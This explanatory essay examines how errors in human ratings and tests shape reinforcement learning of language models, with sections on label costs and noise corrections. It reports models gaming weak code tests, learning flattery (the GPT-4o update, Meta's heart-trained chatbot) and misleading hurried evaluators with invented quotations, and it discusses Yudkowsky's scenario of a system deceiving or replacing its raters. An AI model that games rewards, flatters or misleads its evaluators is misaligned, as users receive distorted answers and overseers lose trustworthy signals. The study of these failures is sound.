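The version trained on the original tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward but did only 0.20 points worse on the new problems. The true difference on the new problems could plausibly be as large as 0.75 points. Even that would be small in absolute terms, but training improved either version by only about two points, so the leaky tests might have prevented more than a third of the possible improvement.

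Some of the extra reward was deserved. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test set, Zhang confirmed that 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or time limits.

The model also did not learn to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set of tests stayed at about 15% throughout training. On the problem that produced the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one trick. Untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. In 800-step runs with two other models, this share again did not grow, although the check on one of them could easily have missed a rise of four points.

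Part of the explanation is that GRPO favours neither program when a correct one and a wrong one for the same problem both pass, but this was also true in the arithmetic task. The more important difference is probably that "python" was approved on every sum, so a habit learned on one question was rewarded on the next, whereas a wrong program that passes three weak tests for one problem gets no reward on another.

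By this reasoning, a faulty answer key for one question should do limited damage, while a preference for confident or long answers could do much more because it applies to nearly every question. Zhang could also predict where the undeserved rewards would go by testing 16 programs per problem before training. This works when there is a better set of tests to compare against, but there is rarely an equivalent for human preferences.

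### Yudkowsky's argument about human raters

People often make the same error on many questions. In an early example that OpenAI described in 2017, people judged video clips of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. The hand learned to move between the ball and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping the ball. Every rater saw the same misleading view, so adding more raters would not have helped.

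Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be deadly, that errors of this sort make human feedback unsafe as a goal for a very powerful system. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.) The argument has four steps:

1. Raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors".
2. The best prediction of their ratings therefore includes the errors, so a system that learns the ratings faithfully learns the errors too.
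3. A system that tries to get the highest possible ratings will favour cases that raters overrate.
4. If the system is powerful enough, some of those cases are disastrous. It could get high ratings by deceiving the raters, or by replacing them with something that always approves.

The fourth step is by far the most speculative. The brass parts illustrate the second step, and the arithmetic experiments show that the third can happen in a simple setting.

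### Does robustness to label noise answer the argument?

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Davis (2024) replies to this kind of argument with a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia finds it plausible in theory that errors in human ratings would reward a system for gaming its training. But she points to the digit classifiers of Rolnick and colleagues, which tolerated twenty noisy labels for every correct one as long as the correct label was the most common. She asks why biased ratings would not also cause only a small loss of performance. The dialogue breaks off before Doomimir answers.

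The digit experiments count against the idea that any regular error ruins learning, because the networks stayed accurate even when the wrong labels favoured one digit. But most of the labels for the brass parts are wrong. The experiments give no reason to expect a network to recover the right answer in such a group, and a network that fits its labels well should learn the wrong answer. Simplicia's reply therefore works only if raters are right more often than wrong about every kind of case the system can recognise.

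Even when raters judge most answers of every kind correctly, training may still favour wrong answers if the system chooses its own answers. Suppose raters approve 80% of correct answers, 10% of plainly wrong answers and 40% of confident wrong answers. On a set of hard questions, the model's honest attempts are right only 30% of the time and plainly wrong otherwise. These attempts earn approval 31% of the time, while confident bluffing earns it 40% of the time, so training favours bluffing unless the model gets better at the questions first. ChatGPT's turn towards flattery in 2025 is a well-known case of a product drifting towards what users approve. A digit classifier cannot drift this way, because its outputs do not change which images it sees or how people label them.

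Experiments that OpenAI published in 2023 are closer to the dispute, because strong language models learned from the labels of weaker ones. The strong models became more accurate than their teachers. Larger models also copied fewer of the teachers' mistakes, which counts against the prediction that more capable learners always pick up more errors. But when the researchers made the teachers' errors easy for the strong model to predict, it copied many of them. Both results fit the brass example, in which the outcome depends on whether the learner can recognise the cases its teacher gets wrong.

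### An approximation that is roughly right everywhere

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023) discusses why such errors would be catastrophic rather than merely harmful. Tyre first objects that a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should lose only a little value. Wentworth agrees that a reward model can be slightly wrong, as long as it is roughly right everywhere. But on this view, the word "bias" wrongly suggests that ratings are always close to the truth, when in some situations they are very far from what people want.

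A reward model can be accurate on average and still make large errors on one kind of answer. For example, it could be within one point of the truth on 99.9% of answers and overrate the rest by 50 points. Its average error would be about one point, but a system that searches for the highest score would tend to pick the overrated answers. Likewise, 90% accuracy in the brass example did not prevent errors on the brass parts.

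Tyre offers several objections. A system trained on, say, a trillion varied examples of happy people might learn a concept of happiness that is fuzzy at the edges but good enough in every way that matters. Training would also penalise obvious abuses, such as locking raters into suits that force them to press "thumbs up". Early in training, before a system knows much about the rating process, it might acquire simpler aims, such as not hurting people, and keep them.

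Wentworth accepts that a system would probably learn something like the human concept of happiness, but doubts that it would pursue happiness, because pursuing high ratings earns more reward whenever the two differ during training. Penalising abuse in a simulation might not help either. A system that understands its training could avoid harming simulated people only because the real raters would mark it down, and it would lose that reason once it could control them. Tyre calls this a good guess but expects real systems to behave in ways nobody has predicted.

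The two agree that Yudkowsky's claim concerns what a powerful system would do if it tried as hard as possible to get high ratings, and that whether training on human feedback produces a system with that goal is a separate question. The arithmetic experiments do not settle that question. Ordinary reinforcement of whatever earned approval explains the fake Python code equally well, and it does not require the models to have a concept of a checker or a plan to control one.

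A commenter on the dialogue objects that strongly optimising a flawed score does not always lead to bad results. In the commenter's example, the score is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. If V and X are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, half of any unusually high score is real value on average, so choosing higher scores still gives better results. But if extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, the highest scores will consist mostly of error.

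Another commenter replies that the errors are not independent of the true value. This objection is right for errors tied to a kind of answer. With "python", the error was large because the answers were wrong, and selecting answers with high scores meant selecting answers with large errors.

### Predicting the rater or judging the answer

In 2015, Paul Christiano, who later led the 2017 work on Atari games and simulated robots, described two things a system could learn from human labels. Suppose people label videos by what they show. One system learns to predict which label a person would give. The other learns how things in the world look on video, and labels each video by what it actually shows. The two systems agree on ordinary videos, so a developer may not be able to tell from the training labels which one they have built.

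The two systems differ on a video that shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it "apple". The system that predicts people's labels may answer "apple", because some people would take the money. The system that judges the content would classify it as text. If another program searched for the video most likely to get the label "apple", it could find bribes and threats using the first system, rather than the apples it would find using the second.

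If raters reward a common misconception, a system that predicts their ratings will repeat it, even if its training text contained enough information to identify the mistake. A system that judges the answer itself might treat those ratings as errors, but only if something else in its training favours the truth, since repeating the misconception fits the ratings better.

Optimists such as Simplicia can point out that language models learn from an enormous amount of text before they see any ratings, and that training on feedback usually penalises them for moving far from what they learned there. Both could favour a model learning to judge the answer itself rather than predict what its raters will say. But the same text contains plenty about how people make mistakes, which would help a model predict its raters.

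To test whether a model has learned to copy raters' mistakes or to correct them, a developer could use questions that raters usually get wrong but whose correct answers are known. Accuracy measured against new ratings cannot show this, because it is higher for a model that copies the mistakes.

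## User ratings and other human approval as a reward

User reactions such as thumbs, hearts and typed complaints are the most plentiful human feedback a chatbot company has. The argument's fifth premise is that the learner's own behaviour does not cause errors. This is less plausible for user reactions than for a fixed set of labels, because the model rewarded for approval also writes the answers that users judge.

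### Luck and compliments

Part of the problem would exist even if users had no biases. Suppose a model writes 100 equally good answers, and each gets one rating with a random error whose standard deviation is one unit. If the developer keeps the top-rated answer, its rating will be about 2.5 units too high on average, because choosing the highest rating favors answers with large positive errors. With 10,000 answers, the top rating would be almost four units too high. Collecting more ratings per answer reduces this error. If 25 people rate each of the 100 answers, the standard deviation of the average rating falls to 0.2, and the top average is about 0.5 units too high.

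Now suppose that users add one unit to their rating of any answer that ends with a compliment, and that five of the 100 answers do. With one rating per answer, one of those five wins about a third of the time. With 25 ratings per answer, one of them wins almost every time, because the random error is then too small to lift an answer without a compliment above them. More ratings reduce the random error but leave the bonus for compliments unchanged. If the developer trains the model on the winners, more of its next 100 answers will end with a compliment.

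### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

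OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update led its model to flatter users. During training, several reward signals score each answer, for example on correctness, safety and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past chats and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI does not say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal.

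A small shift in weights can change which answer wins. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one two points higher. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.1 points. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and collecting more thumbs would not change either result.

The updated model did well on sets of test questions before its release, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version while the others kept the old one, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

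The A/B test had little chance of catching the problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use. The model had just learned to earn the same kind of approval that the thumbs ratings measured. Testing more users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. There were few expert testers, but they judged the model by something other than whether they enjoyed its answers.

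Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process. It also decided that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when the A/B results looked good, and it planned an extra trial phase for volunteers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

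### Hearts and goodbyes

OpenAI published no figures on how the weight of user feedback affected its model, but Meta did for a similar signal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot could attach to replies. Only about one reply in 1,000 got one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts, to predict whether a reply would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of hearts users gave.

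They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to the predicted hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
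| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often send a heart as a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even when the user gave no sign of leaving. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The reward model correctly predicted that farewells attract hearts, and more data would only have confirmed this. But a heart on a farewell was probably often thanks for the whole conversation, and the mistake was to treat it as praise for the farewell itself.

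But farewells account for little of the increase in hearts. If an extra 2% of replies contained "bye" and each was twice as likely to get a heart, the total would rise by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues describe as the main change. Whether the new tone was an improvement depends on the conversation. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may well want a warmer reply. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so hearts would be a bad guide for factual questions.

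At the lower weight, the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes and only a small loss of helpfulness, which suggests that user approval can be useful as a minor part of the reward. They could not measure this benefit precisely because a million prompts produced only about 1,000 hearts per version. The true gain could be from 1% to 19%.

### CharacterFlywheel

*CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of another Meta model, which plays characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its main reward came from trained annotators who compared answers. The researchers also built models to predict user signals, such as whether someone would give a thumbs up or reply within ten minutes. These predictions agreed fairly well with the annotators' preferences, but the researchers found four biases in them:

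- Users often ignore a clarifying question and save their thumbs up for the final answer, so the thumbs model favours wordy answers over questions.
- Thumbs up tend to come at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict ratings from the type of conversation without assessing the answer.
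- The predictions depend too much on the mood of earlier messages and too little on the latest answer.

The biases towards wordy answers and good wishes are probably the most dangerous, because a chatbot can easily stop asking questions and start wishing users a good night. The type of conversation and the earlier messages should distort a choice between answers less, because they are the same for every answer being compared.

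Because of these biases, the researchers did not use the user signals as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They used predicted thumbs up and predicted continuation only as extra scores for ranking sampled answers, then chose examples from those answers for the model to imitate. This still favours answers that users like, but it gives the model less opportunity to find answers that exploit a bias.

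Their twelfth version failed in a different way. On conversations from ordinary users, a reward model preferred its answers to those of the previous version 70.7% of the time. Successful versions had usually scored between 50% and 65%. On internal conversations, the reward model preferred the new version's answers only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long A/B test, engagement depth, which measures how much active users use the product, fell by 2.9%. Engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people use it, hardly changed.

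This time the reward model's prediction was wrong, whereas with the hearts users had behaved as it predicted. According to Meta, training had pushed the model towards kinds of answer on which the reward model was unreliable. The researchers then decided to keep the win rate below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Engagement rose again in the next three versions, but one failure is weak evidence for exactly where the limit should be.

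New labels help with this sort of error. A reward model trained on comparisons collected up to September 2024 was right on 72.5% of test comparisons from its latest batch, but on only 56% to 58% of those from three later batches. Each time the researchers added a new batch to the training data, accuracy on that batch rose to between 72% and 74%. A reward model seems to go out of date as the chatbot and its conversations change. Frequent new judgments keep it useful, and this benefit has little to do with averaging.

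The project also had considerable success. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Between the second and eighth versions, the share of replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. (The engagement figures show that people used the product more, which is not the same as being better off for it.)

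One of the experiments also supports the claim that random errors do little harm. Three annotators judged each pair of answers. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair correctly judged 71.0% of the test pairs on which all three agreed. A model trained only on unanimous labels did no better, at 70.9%.

One of the chatbot's bad habits, using more emojis, came from earlier messages in the conversations rather than from the feedback. When the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, the chatbot's average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps.

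### Feedback that changes as the learner improves

A learner can also change the feedback it gets by becoming more skilled. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. Workers rated each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward). The researchers told each worker that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task.

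The dog did not really learn anything. In the first two rounds, a bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a long detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the ratings for its first step, which was the same in all three groups:

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average rating of the same step |
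|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

Workers rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. The difference between the "alright" and "good" groups was not statistically significant.

Policy shaping and similar methods treat a mark as depending only on the move, so they would count early praise for the detour as permanent evidence in its favour. Once the learner found the shortest route, people would have to criticise the detour enough to cancel that praise. Averaging the marks doesn't help, because people were judging by a different standard each time.

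A learner can instead treat feedback as a comparison with its current behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues used the *advantage function* for this:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the long-term reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the reward it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. The action's advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose three routes are worth 0, 5 and 10 points. The middle route has an advantage of about 5 while the learner nearly always takes the worst route, and about −5 once it nearly always takes the best one, so it makes sense for feedback on the middle route to switch from praise to criticism.

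The researchers built a learning method called COACH on this idea and used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. One of the researchers was the trainer, so the test is weak evidence of how well ordinary users would do.

TAMER, an older method than COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of an action's fixed value. In one test comparing the two, a robot trained with TAMER received many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw a ball. Later it received a single reward for the same behaviour, and it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so TAMER had lowered its estimate of the value of staying still. With COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to do so.

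### Raters who cannot check the answer

In the dog experiment, people could see every step. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tested what happens when checking is hard. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. After the models were trained to earn approval, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their output, but the share that was correct barely changed. In one of the story set-ups, the evaluators' error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

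The trained models had become more persuasive. On the story questions, they backed wrong answers with consistent arguments and invented quotations. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

Researchers dispute how far this result applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories to 482 tokens, or pieces of words, when the average story had about 5,000. The reward models were not given the stories at all. For most questions, the language model therefore could not have worked out the right answer, and the reward model could not have identified it. When they re-ran the original training, the model learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

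They then repeated one set-up with full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. This time the model gave more correct answers as its reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with people or re-run the other set-ups. The original researchers replied that many developers shorten texts in this way, and that a hurried person can't check a long document either.

The evaluators' errors were real, but these objections make the experiment a poor guide to how often normal training misleads people. It is most relevant to cases where neither the model nor the judge has the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, because then only a convincing argument can earn a reward.

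### Who gives feedback

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users give a thumbs up or down. Users who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied, but only 1% of satisfied users leave a rating, compared with 3% of dissatisfied ones. Of 100,000 users, 700 will give a thumbs up and 900 a thumbs down, so only 44% of the ratings will be positive. Having more users won't bring that figure closer to 70%.

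Treating silence as disapproval would not solve this, because, as Wang and colleagues found with copying, satisfied users often do nothing.

Chang and colleagues looked for signals people give unintentionally. They recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 online workers who asked chatbots questions. Given only the text, a standard reward model correctly predicted which of two answers a worker preferred about 55% of the time. Adding the recordings raised this to 64%. By the formula for information per judgment, that is about eight times as much information. The true figure may be lower because the researchers chose the most useful measurements using all their data, including the test data.

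The signal could also be easy to exploit. Mouse movements were most informative for longer answers, partly because people had to scroll to read them. A model rewarded for mouse activity might learn to write answers that need a lot of scrolling.

### Learning from what users write

Users often say what is wrong in their next message. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had an AI model sort the messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of the messages, the user tried again and added feedback, such as a correction or a request for more detail. This feedback was about 21 times as common as praise, which appeared in only 1.25% of messages, and it tells the learner how to improve.

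In one study, researchers had a small language model rewrite each unsatisfactory answer using the user's feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrite. They also gave it a summary of each user's preferences. Ten people compared the trained and untrained models in 500 trials and preferred the trained one 72.6% of the time.

The users' comments accounted for only part of this improvement. In an automated comparison with ChatGPT's original answers, the untrained model won 32.5% of the time. Training on rewrites made without the comments raised this to 46.3%, and using the comments raised it to 52.0%. The training also depended on a reward model to filter out poor examples. Without it, the gain on one group of tests was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. Some users had given harmful feedback or contradicted their earlier requests, and the amount of data did not make up for this.

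With the same amount of data, a model trained on feedback from 1,268 people did better than one trained on feedback from ten, probably in part because different people's quirks partly cancelled out.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, learned from follow-up messages without rewriting answers or training a reward model. They showed the language model a user's next message and recalculated how likely it would have been to write each word of the earlier answer:

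advantage of a word = log P(word, given the conversation and the follow-up) − log P(word, given the conversation alone)

If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the complaint lowers the probability of the extra words, which gives them a negative advantage. Training then makes the model less likely to write them in the first place. A follow-up unrelated to the answer barely changes the probabilities, so it has little effect on training.

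The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Scores on AlpacaEval, which tests how well models respond to instructions, rose from 37.9 to 46.1 for the smallest model and by between 0.9 and 2.6 points for the other three. Most other scores stayed about the same or rose slightly, though the smallest model lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. These results are good evidence that feedback in ordinary conversations is useful for training, even when poor comments are not filtered out.

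But it does not test the fifth premise. WildChat's users were reacting to older versions of ChatGPT, so the models in training could not influence the feedback they learned from. Jin and colleagues also used recorded feedback. A chatbot trained continuously on its own users' feedback could learn which answers make people stop complaining, and some of those answers might be flattering or wrong.

Other researchers disagree about how useful written feedback is. Liu and colleagues had mixed training results and found praise especially hard to trust. Users often praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused, so training towards praised answers could make a model less safe.

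Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such studies underestimate feedback because they rely on AI judges. They had two models revise 1,000 answers from real conversations, with and without the user's comment. The comment raised the share of revisions that fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. Yet when only the revision made with the comment fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred it in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

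These success rates are uncertain because another AI model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check. The evidence is stronger for answers in which the researchers had inserted errors, because agreement was high for those. On these answers, a comment raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller model's from 42.7% to 77.9%.

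Training a model on feedback that improves an answer for one person may make its answers worse for other people. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, a model should not conclude that every pasta recipe should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an AI model to separate such personal requests from advice that would improve the answer for anyone, and it classified only 47.9% of the feedback as advice of that general kind.

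## More labels, better labels or a correction

A developer gets its users' comments almost free, but it has to pay raters for every judgment. The argument's sixth premise was that the developer can afford enough judgments. Whether it can depends partly on how it spends the money.

Suppose a label from a rater who is 90% accurate costs $1, and a label from a rater who is 65% accurate costs 12 cents. Both make independent, random errors. If the developer needs the right answer to one particular question, the majority vote of five $1 labels is right 99% of the time and costs $5. Matching that accuracy takes about 60 of the 12-cent labels, which cost about $7.

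The cheap rater becomes the slightly better buy if the developer wants to train a model on one label per case. The value of a label is then roughly proportional to the square of how far the rater's accuracy exceeds chance, which is 0.40 for the accurate rater and 0.15 for the cheap one. One accurate label is therefore worth about seven cheap ones, which together cost 85 cents, slightly less than the accurate label.

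This advantage depends heavily on the cheap raters' accuracy. If they turn out to be only 60% accurate, it takes 16 of their labels, costing $1.92 in total, to match one accurate label.

The size of the budget matters too. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared ways of spending between $5 and $4,097 on labels for binary text classification. With one training method and a budget of $65, accuracy was 54% when weak labels cost 50 cents each and 75% when they cost one cent. With $1,025 it was 81% and 82%, and with $4,097 it was 86% at either price, so very cheap labels helped most when the developer could afford few good ones.

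### The same case again or a new one

A developer can also choose between getting a second label for an old case and a first label for a new one. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied this choice for test sets used to compare two classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes. They proved that with a large enough budget, one label per case gives the best chance of identifying the more accurate classifier.

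For example, suppose a developer collects three labels per case and each label is right 65% of the time. The majority of the three is right 72% of the time, so its edge over chance is 1.46 times as large as a single label's. But the same budget covers only a third as many cases, which makes the random variation in the result √3, or 1.73, times as large. For any accuracy q above one half, a majority of three multiplies the edge by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is always less than 1.5 and so never makes up for the added variation. Dorner and Hardt's proof covers only large budgets, but they also calculated the exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of smaller budgets and accuracies, and one label per case was always best.

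They list some exceptions. Repetition can help if labels are less accurate on cases that only the better classifier gets right than on cases that only the worse one gets right. This could happen if the worse classifier was trained on some of the test set's mistaken labels. Repetition can also help if the developer wants to know a classifier's exact accuracy, or if new cases are expensive.

By the squared-edge rule, three labels per case at 65% accuracy are better value than one if finding a new case costs more than about 0.8 times as much as labelling it once. In the 2008 simulations by Sheng and colleagues, where five labels per example usually beat one, a new example cost as much as three labels. A language model can write a new pair of answers for much less than a rater charges to compare them, so for preference datasets it is usually better to label new pairs than to relabel old ones.

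The evidence is mixed on whether repeated labels or new examples are more useful for training a classifier, which is a different problem from comparing two finished ones. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled amounts of noise to the labels of handwritten digits and found that repeated labels became more important than new examples as the noise increased. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2021 study that found the opposite for language models with realistic labelling errors.

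A compromise is to buy two labels and pay for a third only if the first two differ. This gives the same answers as a majority of three, but at 65% accuracy it takes an average of 2.5 labels per case instead of three. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a method that also uses each labeller's accuracy to decide when an image has enough labels. In simulations limited to 15,000 labels, this method covered about 50% more images in one comparison and 23% more in another.

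### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

To weight votes in this way, the developer has to know how accurate each rater is. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating this from the votes alone. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each mark the same 100 answers as good or bad:

| Who disagreed with the other two | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 45 |
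| Ann | 13 |
| Ben | 21 |
| Cal | 21 |

In a simplified version of the method, half the answers are good and each rater is equally accurate on good and bad ones. The calculation then goes like this:

1. Assume for now that the majority is always right. Ann agrees with it on 87 answers, and Ben and Cal on 79 each, so their estimated accuracies are 87%, 79% and 79%.
2. Use these figures to calculate how likely each majority is to be right. Ann's vote multiplies the odds by 87/13, or 6.7, and Ben's and Cal's by 3.8 each. When Ann disagrees with both of them, the odds in their favour are about 2.1 to 1, so they have a 68% chance of being right.
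3. Recalculate each rater's accuracy, counting uncertain answers in proportion. Ann now gets 0.32 of a point for each of the 13 answers on which she stood alone. Her estimated accuracy becomes 85%, and Ben's and Cal's 74%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

The accuracy estimates settle at 90% for Ann and 70% for Ben and Cal. At these rates, Ann is right 62% of the time when she disagrees with both of the others, so the method uses her answer instead of the majority's in those 13 cases. If the estimates are correct, this gives about 90 right answers instead of 87.

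The developer cannot tell from votes alone whether raters are better or worse than chance, and so has to assume that most are better. The method also needs several raters to judge the same cases, so a developer who buys one label per case cannot use it. Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting several labels for a small sample first, to check the instructions and the choice of raters.

Shared errors can make the method much worse than an ordinary guess about whom to trust. Suppose Ann is 90% accurate and Ben 70%, but Cal copies all of Ben's marks. Out of 100 answers, Ann will agree with them on about 66 and disagree on the other 34. Step 1 then puts Ben's and Cal's accuracy at 100% and Ann's at 66%, and further rounds change nothing. The method always follows Ben and gets 70 answers right, while following Ann would have gotten 90 right.

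This may partly explain why such estimates helped so little with Kohli's panel of nine AI judges, whose errors were strongly correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a newer method that accounts for influences the judges share. It beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but nobody has tested it as a source of rewards in reinforcement learning.

### Planted questions

A developer can mix in a few questions it already knows the answers to and check how each rater does on them. This can expose raters who copy each other's mistakes. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose such questions for comparisons of chatbot answers, and how to pay raters a bonus for doing well on them.

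They recommend checking raters with questions that have a very clear answer, so that a mistake reflects carelessness rather than a difference in taste. These questions should look like the rest, because raters who recognise them can be careful only on those. In a trial on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, such questions revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell people to pick a particular answer.

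In one model, a rater gives some questions full attention and guesses on the rest. If raters always get the planted questions right when they are attentive, a rater who scores 80% was guessing on about 40% of them, since half the guesses would be correct.

Measuring a rater's accuracy well takes many planted questions. For a rater who is 65% accurate, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with 20 questions and about 5 with 100. Accuracy on clear questions is also weak evidence of accuracy on hard ones, because a rater can get every planted question right and still share a popular misconception about another topic.

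### Correcting for a known error rate

Once the developer has an estimate of how often labels are wrong, it can build that estimate into training. Training tries to reduce a *loss*, a number that is larger the more the model disagrees with the labels. If a label with two options is reversed at random with probability ε, the corrected loss is

((1 − ε) × loss on the label as given − ε × loss on the reversed label) / (1 − 2ε)

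To see why this works, write L for the loss on the right label and W for the loss on the wrong one. The label as given is right with probability 1 − ε, so the average of the top line is

(1 − ε) × ((1 − ε)L − εW) + ε × ((1 − ε)W − εL) = ((1 − ε)² − ε²) × L = (1 − 2ε) × L

The terms with W cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves L. On average, the model therefore gets the same loss as it would with error-free labels.

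The correction increases random variation in the loss. Suppose a model gives the right label a probability of 90%. With the usual logarithmic loss, L is 0.11 and W is 2.30. If 40% of labels are wrong, the corrected loss is −4.3 when the label is right and 6.7 when it is wrong. These still average 0.11, but the gap between them is five times as large as the gap between L and W, so it takes 25 times as many labels to reduce the variation to the same level.

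The correction adds no information. When all labels have the same error rate below one half, a model with ordinary training already learns to favour the right answer, but is too unsure of it. For example, if the right probability is 90% and 40% of labels are wrong, the model learns 58%. The correction is more useful when error rates differ, such as when one group of raters is much more careless than another.

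A wrong estimate of ε brings some of the bias back. If the true rate is 40% and the developer assumes 30%, the average loss is the same as if 25% of the labels were still wrong. Assuming 45% is worse, because the average loss becomes 1.5L − 0.5W, where L is the loss on the correct label and W the loss on the wrong one. This can fall without limit as the model becomes more certain of its answer, so training pushes it towards extreme overconfidence. A developer who estimates the rate from 100 planted questions could easily mistake 40% for 45%.

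### Tests of corrected rewards and preferences

The same formula turns rewards of 1 and 0 into 3 and −2 if 40% of them are wrong. In GRPO, the developer has to apply the correction after calculating the advantages, because that calculation would cancel a correction made earlier.

Gupta and Joshi review two studies that tried such corrections on language models. Cai and colleagues used a variant that needs only the rate at which the checker rejects correct answers. They estimated this rate during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers. When they made the checker reject correct answers because of their format, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of reward models from labelled examples, and their correction raised mathematics scores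 by up to 6.7 points.

Both corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Zhu and Kang tried Cai's variant on answer keys made from the model's own mistakes, and it failed even when they supplied the true error rates. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction on errors that a model can learn to trigger, such as approving any answer that contains a particular word.

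Work on preference labels has run into the same problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study in which labelling errors depended on features of the behaviour being compared. In some settings these errors seriously harmed a leading method for handling noisy preferences, and a method with no explicit protection against noise often did better.

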